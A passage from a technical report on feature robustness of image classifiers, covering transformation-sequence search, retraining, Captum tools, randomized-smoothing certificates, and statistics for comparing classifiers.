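2. Pick sequences to continue from, favouring those that caused low accuracy.
3. Cut pairs of sequences at a random point and swap their ends.
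4. Replace each step with a random new one 10% of the time.
5. Measure the new sequences and repeat.

On handwritten digits, the average accuracy of six networks fell from 99.3% to 16.0% under the worst three-step sequence that random search found for each network, and to 12.2% under the worst that evolutionary search found. Evolutionary search did better with fewer tries. It tested 6,000 sequences per network, in six runs of 1,000 from which the researchers took the best, while random search tested 10,000.

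Guided search helped because most sequences reduced accuracy only a little. For one network, the researchers set an accuracy threshold that only one random sequence in a thousand would push the network below. Evolutionary search found such a sequence after about 310 tries on average, whereas 310 random tries would have only about a one-in-four chance of finding one.

The comparison on CIFAR-10 is less even, because random search tried 1,000 sequences while evolutionary search had three runs of about 1,000 each. With five steps, accuracy fell from 94.6% to 72.4% under random search and to 56.5% under evolutionary search. The evolutionary results varied a lot between networks, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, so a single evolutionary run can evidently fall far short of the most damaging sequence.

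These results are not feature counts, because the attacker could repeat a transformation. A three-step sequence might brighten a picture three times and change only one feature. About 32% of all three-step sequences repeat at least one transformation. Repeats can also take a feature outside its permitted range, since three permitted increases in brightness may add up to more than the tester would permit.

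The researchers also applied the same sequence to every image, to find which conditions a classifier handles badly in general. An attacker in a feature robustness test can choose a different set of changes for each image, and so would lower accuracy at least as much. If the three steps are all different and the digits stay readable, an accuracy of 12.2% means R(3) is at most 12.2% on those digits.

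Volpi and Murino acknowledge that their search doesn't check whether the altered images stay readable, and that they relied on choosing suitable transformations and keeping sequences short. When they attacked a widely used face detector, five-step sequences cut its accuracy from 87.8% to 51.6% with random search and to 17.4% with evolutionary search. They noticed that the detector tended to fail when parts of the face, such as the nose, were no longer visible, so some of those failures might not count if someone checked that the label still applied.

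### Retraining on the worst sequences

Volpi and Murino then used the same searches to train better networks. They trained a network for a while, searched for a sequence that it handled badly, added that sequence to a pool, and continued training on pictures altered by sequences from the pool. For comparison, they trained other networks on random sequences without searching. They then ran new searches against every network. The figures are percentages of pictures labelled correctly:

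| Training | Digits: unaltered | Digits: random search | Digits: evolutionary search | CIFAR-10: unaltered | CIFAR-10: random search | CIFAR-10: evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.3 | 16.0 | 12.2 | 94.6 | 72.4 | 56.5 |
| Random sequences | 99.3 | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.4 | 89.9 | 86.2 |
| Sequences from random search | 99.2 | 97.7 | 97.9 | 95.0 | 90.4 | 86.7 |
| Sequences from evolutionary search | 99.3 | 97.9 | 97.7 | 94.6 | 91.5 | 91.3 |

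Training on random sequences gives most of the improvement, and searching adds a few points more. None of the methods noticeably reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures. Each search during training tried about 100 sequences, which was enough to find useful training material, but a search that short would be weak evidence that a network is robust.

Some of the benefit carried over to pictures from other sources. Networks trained only on plain handwritten digits labelled 36.5% of photographed house numbers correctly after ordinary training, 39.5% after training on random sequences and 48.9% after training with evolutionary search. But the attacks in the table use the same transformations as the training, so a few changes could still be enough to change these networks' labels if the list included rotation or occlusion.

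### Gradient steps with a learned order

Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, use the gradient to choose amounts for five features: hue, saturation, rotation, brightness and contrast. Their attack searches separately for each image and adjusts one feature at a time:

1. Choose an order, and a random starting amount for each feature within its range.
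2. Apply the first feature and check whether a slightly larger amount would raise or lower the classifier's error.
3. Move the amount a fixed step in the direction that raises the error, without leaving the range, and repeat up to ten times.
4. Apply the next feature to the resulting picture and adjust it in the same way.
5. If the label hasn't changed after the last feature, choose another order and try again, up to a limit of five.

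The search stops as soon as the label changes. If the image can be rotated up to ten degrees either way, each step is 2.5 degrees, so ten steps are enough to cross the whole range.

The gradient can't adjust an order directly, because there is nothing halfway between rotating first and brightening first. Hsiung and colleagues instead use a table of weights with a row for each position in the order and a column for each feature. Each row and column adds up to 1. If the first row gives rotation a weight of 0.7 and brightness 0.3, the program mixes 70% of the rotated picture with 30% of the brightened one and passes the mixture on to the second row. Weights can change by small amounts, so the program can follow the gradient towards weights that raise the error. It then converts the table into an actual order and applies the changes to the real picture in that order. The mixtures are used only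 to choose the order and aren't counted as attacks.

Learning the order of the changes made the attack stronger. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 95.2% on unaltered pictures, 59.7% when the attack used a random order, and 44.2% when it learned the order. On ImageNet the figures were 76.1%, 31.2% and 20.6%. A tester who fixes one order to save time could therefore miss many attacks.

The attack worked better when it adjusted the features in turn than when it adjusted them all at once. Of the pictures that the same CIFAR-10 network had labelled correctly, the attack with a learned order flipped 53.6% when it adjusted one feature at a time and 30.9% when it adjusted them all together. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that more variables make the search harder. They also found that success fell by about 2% if the search continued after the label had changed. A search should save every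 success, because later steps can undo it.

In another test with all five features in a fixed order, gradient search with ten steps and five random starting points did better than a grid search and took much less computation. The results for rotation and shift, which seem to contradict this, came from a different setup. Engstrom and colleagues' grid covered only three numbers, with 775 settings, and their gradient search started from a single point. A grid over five features has to be much coarser to keep the same number of settings, and using several starting points makes it less likely that every gradient run ends at a poor local maximum.

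This attack doesn't produce a feature count on its own either. It starts each feature it applies at a random amount, so a success after five features doesn't show that all five were needed. To get a count, the tester has to run the attack separately on each of the 31 sets. With ten steps per feature and at most five orders per set, that takes up to 4,000 gradient steps per image, or 20,000 with five starting points for each order. A gradient step takes perhaps three times as much computing as a plain run, but the total is still far less than the 13.3 million runs needed to try ten amounts of every feature in every order.

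Combining grid search and gradient search is probably best. Trying ten amounts of each feature, alone and in pairs in both orders, takes only 2,050 settings, so a grid is practical for these small sets, and the tester can even try more than ten amounts. For larger sets, the tester can use gradient search from several starting points, or evolutionary search if the network's parameters aren't available.

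### Longer sequences with the same features

Sun, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective Evolutionary Search of Variable-length Composite Semantic Perturbations*, extended this kind of attack by letting it use the same change more than once. In one example on ImageNet, a three-step attack succeeded on 23.8% of images. Using rotation and saturation twice each made it five steps long and raised the success rate to 35.5%.

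Both attacks used three distinct features. Sun and colleagues also reduced the range of each repeated step so that the total stayed within the original limit. If the original range for rotation was ten degrees either way, each of two rotations could be at most five degrees. The length of a sequence therefore doesn't measure feature robustness. Counting steps would suggest that the attacker needed five changes for some pictures, when three features were enough.

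The researchers attribute the improvement mainly to the new random starting amount that the attack draws each time it applies a feature. Repeating a feature therefore gives the gradient search another chance to avoid a low peak. They tested this with rotation alone on a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks. One rotation succeeded on 8.3% of pictures, two smaller ones on 8.7% and three on 9.7%. Doubling the number of gradient steps for a single rotation made no difference.

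That effect is small, and repeats also let the attacker make pictures that a single change can't. Rotating a photograph by five degrees and then back again leaves it upright but slightly blurred, because each rotation blends neighbouring pixels. Repeats can also slightly exceed a limit when the amounts multiply. Two increases of 15% in saturation make 32%, and the limit in this study is 30%. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a repeated change doesn't stay strictly within the original range, because the second step starts from an already changed picture.

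Their larger comparison shows how much a search can miss with the same list of features. On an ImageNet network trained to resist attacks, they compared sequences that used each of the five features once with sequences of eight steps that repeated some of them:

| Search method | Each feature once | Eight steps, same five features |
|---|---|---|
| Random search for the sequence | 25.8% | 43.6% |
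| Neighbourhood search | 32.1% | 55.0% |

Neighbourhood search changes one step of a sequence at a time, keeps any improvement, and then tries a longer sequence. The strongest combination succeeded more than twice as often as the weakest, and every attack used the same five features. The shorter attacks may have been weaker than necessary, because Sun and colleagues gave them two gradient steps per feature in their main experiments, while Hsiung and colleagues had used ten.

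A tester can still apply a feature repeatedly to find attacks, as long as the count includes each feature only once and the combined change stays within that feature's range. The tester should also check whether a single rotation by the total angle changes the label. If it doesn't, the attack may depend on the extra blurring from repeated rotation, which is arguably a separate feature.

### What Captum computes

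Captum, a free library for examining neural networks built with PyTorch, has a *Robustness* module with two tools that help with feature testing.

AttackComparator runs a list of attacks on the same pictures and reports the average, best and worst result for each attack it repeats. A Captum tutorial applies it to about 500 CIFAR-10 pictures and a small network that labels 57.2% of them correctly. Average accuracy falls to 48.6% with random rotations of up to 30 degrees. Accuracy falls to 7.5% if the attacker can choose the worst of 100 rotations for each picture, so reporting only the average would understate how much rotation can reduce accuracy.

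MinParamPerturbation finds the smallest amount of one change that makes the network misclassify an image. In the tutorial, it increases the blur on a picture of a truck until the network labels it a car, which happens when the blur covers a 7-by-7-pixel square. The tool can show that a single change is enough, but it doesn't count how many changes are needed. To test pairs and larger sets, the tester has to write the combined change and the loop over sets.

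The tutorial does count one kind of change, the blanking out of pixels. It ranks small squares of the truck picture by how much they matter to the classification, then blanks them out in that order until the label changes, which happens at 304 of the picture's 1,024 pixels. It tries only one order, so a different selection of squares might change the label with fewer pixels.

In Captum's source code, MinParamPerturbation can look for the smallest amount of a change that alters the label by trying amounts one after another or by binary search, which tests the middle of the range and discards half of it each time. Binary search is only safe if every amount above the smallest successful one also changes the label. Suppose a picture changes its label only between 8 and 12 degrees of rotation. A binary search from 0 to 30 tests 15 degrees, where the label is still correct, discards everything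 below 15, and reports that no rotation works. Engstrom and colleagues found that the angles that fool a network often have gaps between them, so the one-by-one mode is safer.

That mode starts at the lowest number in the range, so for rotations from −30 to 30 degrees it reports the first success counting up from −30, rather than the smallest turn. It also leaves out the upper limit, and when given several pictures at once it stops as soon as any one is misclassified. Searching each direction separately, setting the upper limit slightly above the intended maximum, and testing one picture at a time avoids these problems.

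Foolbox, another library of attacks, has similar tools that find the smallest reduction in contrast that fools a classifier, by either kind of search.

### Recent search methods

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 search over changes to images, though for other purposes. The most useful for counting features may be *Evaluating and Enhancing Segmentation Model Robustness with Metamorphic Testing* (2025), which uses a genetic algorithm (another name for evolutionary search) to attack networks that label each part of a picture separately. The algorithm can randomly add a transformation to a sequence or remove one. When it swaps pieces between two sequences, it cuts only between complete transformations, so the results are still valid sequences.

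A tester could adapt this by ranking sequences first by whether they flip the label and then by how many distinct features they use. The search would then look for shorter versions of successful attacks as well as new ones. Like any evolutionary search, it could miss the smallest set.

*Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) combines several geometric transformations to test models that guide underwater robots. Metamorphic testing means changing an input in a known way and checking that the output responds as it should. Feature robustness tests use the same idea. According to the study, few researchers have combined metamorphic testing with automated search.

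Evolutionary search also works on properties without names. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (Nesmachnow and Toutouh, 2025) searched the input numbers of a generative model for pictures that a classifier gets wrong. The search succeeded in up to 35% of cases for handwritten digits and up to 75% for pictures of objects. But nobody can say how many features such an attack changes, for the same reason that nobody can say it for Dunn and colleagues' attacks on a generator's layers.

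Attacks that search for pixel noise often run with default step sizes and other fixed settings, which can make a classifier look more robust than it is. Mura and colleagues (2025) developed a method that chooses these settings automatically and compared it with competing attacks on 12 robust models. Searches over named features have the same problem, because a step of 2.5 degrees might suit one network but skip every angle that changes the label for another.

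### Checks that reveal a failed search

The simplest way to check whether a search stopped too early is to give it more tries. If accuracy is still falling when the tries run out, it did. On Engstrom and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network, a tester who stopped after ten random settings would have missed attacks on 17% of the pictures. For a grid, the equivalent check is to halve the spacing and see whether the network misclassifies any more pictures.

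A gradient search also needs several random starting points, and the tester should keep adding them until the number of pictures whose labels flip levels off. Adding a different kind of search is even better, because it may fail on different pictures. For rotation and shift, a tester who used only gradient search would have discovered that it was missing attacks by also trying ten random guesses. A set of changes should count as successful if any of the searches found an attack using it.

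Successful attacks on other images are a good source of settings to try. If a rotation of seven degrees with slightly lower contrast fools the classifier on many images, it is worth trying on every image that still has no successful attack. This takes one run per image for each setting.

The results can also contradict each other. If a search succeeds with brightness alone but fails with brightness and contrast together, the search with both has missed an attack, and it has probably missed attacks on other images too. This check works only if the tester runs the larger search independently at least once, rather than copying the smaller set's success into the table.

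A tester can also plant a weakness to test the search. A few lines of code around the classifier could return a wrong label whenever an image is tilted four to six degrees and is slightly darker than the original. The tester knows that these two changes are enough, so a search that reports a count of three has failed. Narrowing the planted range shows how small a weakness the search can find.

Finally, the tester should check that a successful attack needs all of its features. Suppose the search finds an attack that combines higher brightness, higher contrast and a rotation of four degrees. The tester sets the rotation back to zero and runs the classifier again. If the label is still wrong, and a person would still recognise the picture, the count is at most two. The tester then repeats the test for brightness and contrast. Reducing a five-feature attack in this way takes at most 14 runs.

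Foolbox's *Decision-based attacks* page describes a similar method for pixels. The method starts from an image that already fools the classifier and uses binary search to move each input value back towards the original.

Suppose an attack combines rotation, brightness and contrast, and the correct label returns when the rotation is removed. The rotation may still be unnecessary, because brightness and contrast might be enough at different amounts. The tester should therefore search that pair again, starting from the amounts in the successful attack. Only a proof that covers every permitted amount can rule out the smaller sets, no matter how many searches fail.

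## Proving that no smaller set of changes works

If the best known attack on an image uses three changes, a tester must rule out every change on its own and every pair to prove that the image's feature robustness is exactly three. A certificate is a proof that a given set of changes cannot alter the label at any permitted amounts.

### What a lower bound requires

In the running example, proving that an image needs at least three changes takes 25 certificates. Five cover the single changes, and 20 cover the ten pairs of features in both orders. Many certificates rely on random sampling and have a small chance of being wrong. If each holds with 99.9% confidence, the chance that at least one of the 25 is wrong is at most 25 × 0.1% = 2.5%, so all 25 hold with at least 97.5% confidence.

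The 20 certificates for pairs are enough on their own. The range for each change includes leaving the image as it is, so a certificate for brightness followed by rotation also covers brightness alone. Single changes are still worth trying first, because they are easier to certify and the proof can't succeed if one of them fails.

The tester needs 2,375 certificates to cover all 95 correctly labelled images. With 99.9% confidence in each, two or three may be wrong. To be 97.5% sure that they all hold, the tester needs about 99.999% confidence in each.

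A failed certificate doesn't show that an attack exists. If the tester certifies all single changes but only some pairs, and the best known attack uses three changes, the feature robustness is two or three. Similarly, the share of test images certified against every set of up to k features is a lower bound on R(k), and the share for which the best search finds no attack is an upper bound.

Certificates are also stricter than the definition of feature robustness, which excludes altered pictures that a person would no longer label correctly. In the earlier example of a pale bird against a pale sky, changing brightness and contrast together could erase the bird. A certificate for that pair of changes would require the classifier to label even the blank picture "bird". Allowing a wide range for each change can therefore make a proof impossible even when no valid attack exists.

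If a feature has only a few settings, a tester can check them all. For example, an image can only shift by a limited number of whole pixels, so a complete grid search over shifts is a proof. Rotation and brightness vary continuously, so they need a different method.

### Randomized smoothing

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) certifies named changes with randomized smoothing, which replaces the classifier with a smoothed version. To smooth a classifier against brightness changes, the program makes many copies of the picture, shifts the brightness of each by a random amount, runs the original classifier on every copy, and returns the most common label.

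Suppose the random shifts follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation σ of 0.4, and 90% of the copies get the label "dog". An attacker brightens the picture by 0.2. The program adds its random shifts to the attacker's, so the total shift follows a bell curve of the same width centred on 0.2. The two curves overlap heavily, which limits how many votes can change. "Dog" still gets at least 78% of the votes. If the attacker brightens the picture by 0.4 instead, "dog" gets at least 61%.

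The largest shift that cannot change the winner is

R = (σ ÷ 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

where p_A is the winning label's share of the votes, p_B is the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. For 90% and 10%, Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.4 × 1.28, or about 0.51. The proof covers every shift up to 0.51, and it treats the original classifier as a black box.

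The program estimates the true shares from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit for p_A. Li and colleagues used 100,000 random copies per picture for changes like brightness and accepted a 0.1% chance of error per certificate.

### Changes that combine exactly

The proof works because the attacker's shift and the random shift add up to a single shift. Li and colleagues call a change resolvable if applying it twice always gives the same picture as applying it once by some other amount. Gaussian blur is resolvable because the squares of the radii add up, so blurring with a radius of 3 and then 4 is the same as blurring once with a radius of 5. Brightness and contrast are resolvable as a pair. Shifts by whole pixels are also resolvable if the program fills the gap at the edge with a mirror image of the picture.

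Brightness, contrast, shift and blur are also resolvable when combined, so a single smoothed classifier can have a certificate that covers all 15 sets of one to four of these features. One batch of random copies is enough, with a 0.1% chance of error for all 15 sets together. The certificate assumes that the brightness change comes first, followed by contrast, shift and blur. Some other orders reduce to this one. For example, halving the pixel values and then adding 0.1 is the same as adding 0.2 and then halving, so a certificate with a wide enough brightness range covers both orders.

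Li and colleagues leave out clipping, the step that cuts pixel values off at 0 and 1. With clipping, raising a pixel from 0.8 by 0.3 and then lowering it by 0.3 leaves it at 0.7 instead of 0.8, so the two brightness changes no longer add up exactly. The certificate therefore doesn't cover attacks that push pixels past those limits.

### Rotation and scaling

Rotating a picture by 15 degrees twice doesn't give exactly the same picture as rotating it once by 30 degrees, because each rotation blends neighbouring pixels. Li and colleagues therefore smooth with random pixel noise instead of random rotations, and combine this with a grid of angles:

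1. Rotate the picture to each of many closely spaced angles.
2. At each angle, vote over noisy copies to find R, now an L2 distance within which the smoothed label cannot change.
3. Calculate an upper limit M on the L2 distance between the picture at any angle in the range and the nearest picture on the grid.
4. If M is smaller than the smallest R, and the label is the same at every grid point, no angle in the range can change it.

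Unlike an ordinary grid search, this also covers the angles between the grid points. To find M, the program measures distances at a second, finer set of angles and calculates a limit on how fast the distance can change between them. This doesn't require running the classifier. For CIFAR-10 images, with 556 angles on the first grid and 200 finer ones in each gap, it took less than two seconds on average.

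Voting is far slower. One picture could need 5.6 million runs, from up to 10,000 noisy copies at each of 556 angles, but the program usually stops much sooner because it only has to show that R is larger than M. Certifying rotation and scaling together in the same way would require a grid over both, with about 309,000 points if scaling needed as many steps as rotation.

### Which combinations TSS certified

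The table shows what percentage of 500 test pictures the smoothed classifiers labelled correctly with a certificate, and what percentage they still labelled correctly under the strongest attack the researchers tried.

| Changes allowed | CIFAR-10: certified | CIFAR-10: under attack | ImageNet: certified | ImageNet: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±40% | 87.0 | 87.2 | 70.0 | 70.4 |
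| Brightness and contrast ±40% | 82.4 | 85.8 | 61.4 | 68.4 |
| Blur, shift, brightness and contrast | 58.2 | 67.6 | 32.8 | 47.4 |
| Rotation ±30° | 63.6 | 69.2 | 30.4 | 37.8 |
| Rotation ±30°, brightness ±20% | 61.4 | 68.2 | 26.8 | 36.8 |
| Scaling ±30% | 58.8 | 67.0 | 26.4 | 36.4 |
| Scaling ±30%, brightness ±30% | 54.2 | 66.8 | 23.4 | 36.0 |

In the row with four changes, the ranges were narrower on CIFAR-10, with shifts of up to five pixels and changes in brightness and contrast of up to 10%. If the feature set contains only those four changes, applied in the certified order and without clipping, between 58.2% and 67.6% of the pictures have infinite feature robustness. The gap between the two figures is the 9.4% of pictures with neither a successful attack nor a proof.

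These results don't give a lower bound for the running example. Li and colleagues certified only two of the example's ten pairs of features, brightness with contrast and brightness with rotation. They also used different smoothing for different changes, so the rows of the table describe different classifiers. To prove a count of at least three, all the certificates have to apply to the same classifier. The figures date from 2021 and may not reflect the current limit of such methods.

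### The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier

The proof applies only to the smoothed version of the tester's original network, so an owner who wants the guarantee has to deploy that version. It needs many runs per picture and is often less accurate. On ImageNet, the version smoothed for rotation labelled 46.2% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 74.4% for an ordinary network. Under attack by rotation, it labelled 37.8% correctly, about the same as the ordinary network's 37.0%. The separate version smoothed for scaling labelled 50.8% of unaltered pictures correctly. Under attack by scaling, it labelled 36.4% correctly, compared with 49.8% for the ordinary network.

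Smoothing helped much more against combinations of changes. When the attacker could change blur, shift, brightness and contrast, an ordinary ImageNet network labelled 4.0% of pictures correctly, while the smoothed version had certificates for 32.8%.

Other methods certify a network directly by calculating limits on its outputs. DeepG, which Li and colleagues compared with their own method, certified 62.5% of CIFAR-10 pictures for rotations of up to 10 degrees, but only 10.6% for rotations of up to 30 degrees. It could not handle ImageNet. For a large network and wide ranges of change, the only proof available may therefore be about a different classifier.

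### Changes without a convenient formula

Defocus blur, zoom blur, rotational blur and pixelation don't combine exactly, and working out a separate proof for each is difficult. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, instead train a second network to imitate the change. It has the form

altered picture = H(F₁(amount) + F₂(picture)),

where F₁ and F₂ turn the amount and the picture into lists of numbers and H turns their sum into a picture. Because the amount enters by addition, part of the change behaves like a brightness shift. The smoothed classifier draws random amounts to handle that part, and adds random noise inside the imitating network to handle the rest.

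The extra noise comes at a cost. In the simplest version, the formula for R stays the same, but with σ replaced by

1 ÷ √(1/σ₁² + m²/σ₂²).

Here σ₁ is the spread of the random amounts, σ₂ is the spread of the internal noise, and m measures the part of the change that doesn't combine exactly. If m is zero, the effective spread is σ₁. If σ₁ is 0.5, σ₂ is 0.1 and m is 0.2, the effective spread falls to 0.35, and R shrinks by the same proportion. Hao and colleagues also reduce R slightly to allow for errors in the imitation, so the certificate applies to the real change.

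These are the percentages of CIFAR-10 pictures labelled correctly:

| Change | Ordinary: under attack | Smoothed: under attack | Smoothed: certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 38.2 | 49.2 | 45.3 |
| Rotational blur | 33.1 | 45.0 | 39.7 |
| Defocus blur | 16.6 | 25.5 | 25.0 |

The certified figures are close to the results under attack, so few of the pictures that withstood the attacks lack a proof. For rotations of up to 10 degrees, Hao and colleagues certified 65.6% of pictures, while TSS certified 70.6% using a calculation designed for rotation. Except for brightness combined with contrast, Hao and colleagues tested one change at a time, so most of their results can rule out a feature robustness of one but not of two.

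### Regions of a picture as a game

Another line of work divides the picture into regions and treats the search for attacks as a game between two players. *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017) describes the first version, in which the features are keypoints found by SIFT, a standard program that picks out distinctive spots in a picture without a neural network. Player I chooses a keypoint, and player II chooses pixels near it and makes them lighter or darker. They take turns until the label changes or the picture is too far from the original. Player I wants the label to change at the smallest possible distance from the original, and player II may help, oppose or choose at random.

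Wu and colleagues developed this into a method with both upper and lower bounds. Their features are groups of pixels that don't overlap and together cover the whole picture. Player I chooses a group, and player II changes one value in it by a fixed step. Player II now always wants the smallest distance to a wrong label, and player I has one of two aims:

- In the cooperative game, player I has the same aim. The result is the distance to the nearest adversarial example anywhere around the picture, which the researchers call the maximum safe radius.
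- In the competitive game, player I tries to keep the distance as large as possible by steering player II towards resistant groups. The researchers call this result "feature robustness".

Suppose the competitive game gives a distance of 5. An attacker who can alter the picture by 5 or more will succeed whichever groups player I chooses. If the attacker can alter it by at most 4, player I can stop the attack by choosing the right groups. The distance therefore measures how much it would help to restrict the attacker to certain regions.

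The upper bounds come from a search that plays many partly random games and keeps the best attack. A lower bound requires a limit on how fast the network's scores can change. Suppose the score for "dog" is 0.8, the next highest is 0.1, and neither can change by more than 0.5 per unit of distance. The gap of 0.7 can then shrink by at most 1 per unit, so no picture within a distance of 0.7 can have a different label. The program can therefore test a fine grid of pictures and draw conclusions about those in between. It works outwards from the original and raises the lower bound as it rules out nearby grid points.

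The two bounds eventually meet in theory, to within the error of the grid, but the grid needed in practice is enormous. For a CIFAR-10 picture and the L2 norm, the error is up to about 28 times the step size (half of √3072). Keeping the error below 0.1 takes about 277 steps for each of the 3,072 values. For one handwritten 4, the upper bound reached 2.84 after a few rounds, while the lower bound was only 0.012. For a picture of a ship divided into ten groups, three rounds of the competitive game lowered the upper bound from 2.38 to 1.75, with a lower bound of roughly 0.5.

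Even if the bounds met, they would give a distance rather than a count, so a faint change spread over ten groups could count as smaller than a strong change to one. The proof also relies on small changes to the image having a small effect on the result. This holds for distance but not for a count, which rises from one to two when one pixel in an untouched region changes by 0.001. Wu and colleagues state that their guarantees don't extend to the L0 norm, which is also a count.

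The underlying idea could still help if a tester applied it to one set of named features at a time. Suppose the correct label leads by at least 0.3 at every tested angle, and the lead can change by at most 0.1 per degree. Testing every five degrees would then be enough, since no angle is more than 2.5 degrees from a tested one. The hard part is proving a limit per degree small enough to be useful.

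### A certificate that counts

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, come closest to a certified count. They studied concept bottleneck models, which first judge whether a picture shows certain named attributes and then choose a label from those judgements. They found that these models were not consistently more robust than ordinary classifiers.

Zhang and colleagues used pictures from a generative model with an internal list of concepts, each either present or absent. Flipping a concept and letting the model finish the picture changes that attribute. They used two kinds of smoothing. The first adds noise to the generator's input numbers and certifies a distance rather than a number of named features. The second flips each concept at random with a fixed probability, takes a vote on the label, and certifies that no set of up to Δ flips can change the winning label.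 In this report's terms, the smoothed classifier has a feature robustness of at least Δ + 1.

With 18 concepts, a certificate for three flips rules out all 987 sets of one, two or three concepts. One certificate can cover them all because the proof depends only on how many concepts the attacker flips, not on which ones or in what order.

The required agreement rises steeply with the number of flips. If the program flips each concept with a probability of 10%, the winning label needs more than 94.4% of the votes to certify one flip, 99.38% for two and 99.93% for three. The researchers used 1,000 random samples per picture. At their confidence level and with ten classes, even a unanimous vote only establishes that the label's share is at least 99.40%, which is enough for two flips but not three. The table compares the resulting limit on certifiable flips, calculated from their formulas, with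 their results for an ordinary classifier on RIVAL-10, a dataset with ten classes and 18 concepts.

| Chance of flipping each concept | Most flips that 1,000 samples can certify | Average number certified |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 2 | 1.83 |
| 20% | 4 | 3.00 |

The first two averages are at or near the ceiling, so they mainly reflect the number of samples. On CUB, a collection of images of 200 bird species for which the researchers used 15 concepts, the average was below 0.01 at every setting. This reflects a real weakness of the classifier, since flipping a single concept at random changed its label 42.7% of the time.

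Some of those changes may not be mistakes, however. If a flip changes the colour of a bird's wing, the picture may now show a different species. Zhang and colleagues compared each answer with the label that both of their classifiers gave the original picture, and didn't have people relabel the altered pictures. They also tested only generated pictures. To certify a photograph this way, a tester would first need a generator that could reproduce it.

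For lists this short, a tester could skip smoothing and check every set of up to three flips. Each concept has only two settings, so this takes 987 runs, slightly fewer than the 1,000 samples behind each certificate. The result would be exact and apply to the original classifier. Smoothing becomes worthwhile with longer lists. The bird dataset has 112 annotated concepts in total, and checking every set of up to three would take about 234,000 runs per picture.

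## Reading the curve and comparing classifiers

Two classifiers can have the same median feature robustness but fail in very different ways. Call the classifier in the running example A, and suppose the tester runs the test on a second classifier, B, with the same 100 images, features and ranges.

| Most features the attacker may change | A: still correct | B: still correct | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
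| 0 | 95 | 90 | 5 |
| 1 | 75 | 82 | −7 |
| 2 | 45 | 40 | 5 |
| 3 | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| 4 | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| 5 | 22 | 10 | 12 |

Classifiers A and B both have a median of two changes, but B is better against an attacker who can make only one. Single changes flip 20 of A's images and only 8 of B's. Allowing a second change flips another 30 of A's images and another 42 of B's, which brings both totals to 50.

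A few images can also change the median. If three more of A's images kept their label after two changes, the total would be 48 of 95 and A's median would rise to three, while B would need six more.

### Which points to report

If the list of features is short, the tester should publish every point on the curve. The first and last points are the easiest to compare between studies, because merging or splitting features doesn't change them. R(1) is the most useful of the other points, since it shows how often a single change is enough to change the label.

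McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, suggest summarising an accuracy curve in one number. They object to reporting only the smallest change that flips a label, because this doesn't distinguish a classifier that stays fairly accurate under larger changes from one that collapses. They instead set a threshold at the lowest accuracy that still makes the classifier worth using. For a machine that sorts post by reading handwriting, for example, an error rate above 5% might cost more than the machine saves. The score is the area under the curve up to the point where accuracy falls below the threshold.

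Earlier work measured the size of a change by pixel distance. The number of changed features is always a whole number, so the tester can add up the points on the curve instead of measuring the area under it. With a threshold of 80%, classifier A scores 95 and classifier B scores 90 + 82 = 172. With a threshold of 20%, A scores 291 and B scores 212. Which classifier scores higher depends on the threshold, so the tester should set it before seeing the results.

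### Images that start wrong and images that never flip

A classifies five more unchanged images correctly than B, which accounts for part of its lead at two changes. Dividing each curve by its own R(0) removes this initial difference. After two changes, A keeps 45 ÷ 95 = 47.4% of its correct images and B keeps 40 ÷ 90 = 44.4%, so A's lead shrinks from five points to three. B's lead after one change grows from 7 points to 12.

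Many papers instead report the attack success rate, which is 100% minus this share, or the percentage of correctly labelled images whose label the attack changes. For one change it is 21.1% for A and 8.9% for B. A classifier that labels only the easiest images correctly can have a very low attack success rate, so the rate should be reported with R(0). For somebody choosing a classifier to use, R(k) is usually more relevant because it counts every error.

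Altering a picture can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 models that answer questions about pictures, using 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy, so they tracked the answers that started right separately from those that started wrong. The feature robustness curve already separates the two, since an image that starts wrong has a count of zero and stays there. A tester who only measures accuracy on the altered pictures could miss real damage. If a change in brightness spoils six correct answers and repairs four wrong ones, the number of correct answers falls by only two.

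The tester should record the 22 images that A never gets wrong as "more than five", and state how many have a certificate and how many only survived the search. If there are certificates for every limit, the tester can draw two curves for each classifier, one from the certificates and one from the attacks. A is certainly better than B on these images at a given limit if the share of A's images with a certificate is higher than the share of B's images that survived attack.

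### Sampling error

The 100 images are a sample, and another 100 would give slightly different curves. For a share p of n images, an approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n).

For R(1), this gives 66.5% to 83.5% for A and 74.5% to 89.5% for B. Both classifiers were tested on the same images, and an unusually hard image tends to lower both scores, so the overlap between these intervals isn't the right test of whether the classifiers differ.

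Only the images on which the two classifiers differ matter for the comparison. Suppose that, of 100 images, 71 keep their label after one change with both classifiers, 14 with neither, 4 only with A and 11 only with B. B leads by 7 percentage points, and the standard error of that lead is √(15 − 7² ÷ 100) ÷ 100, or about 3.8 points. The 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 14.5 points, so A could still be the better classifier. If each of the 15 images on which they differ were equally likely to favor A or B, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time. With 1,000 images in the same proportions, the interval would be about 4.6 to 9.4 points, and B's lead would be fairly secure.

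The tester can get intervals for the whole curve by resampling, which means drawing 100 images at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculating both curves from the results for those images. After a few thousand resamples, the middle 95% of the values at each limit gives the interval. All the results for an image must stay together, because its result at one limit is related to its result at the next.

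None of this covers attacks that the search missed, so both classifiers also need an equally thorough search.

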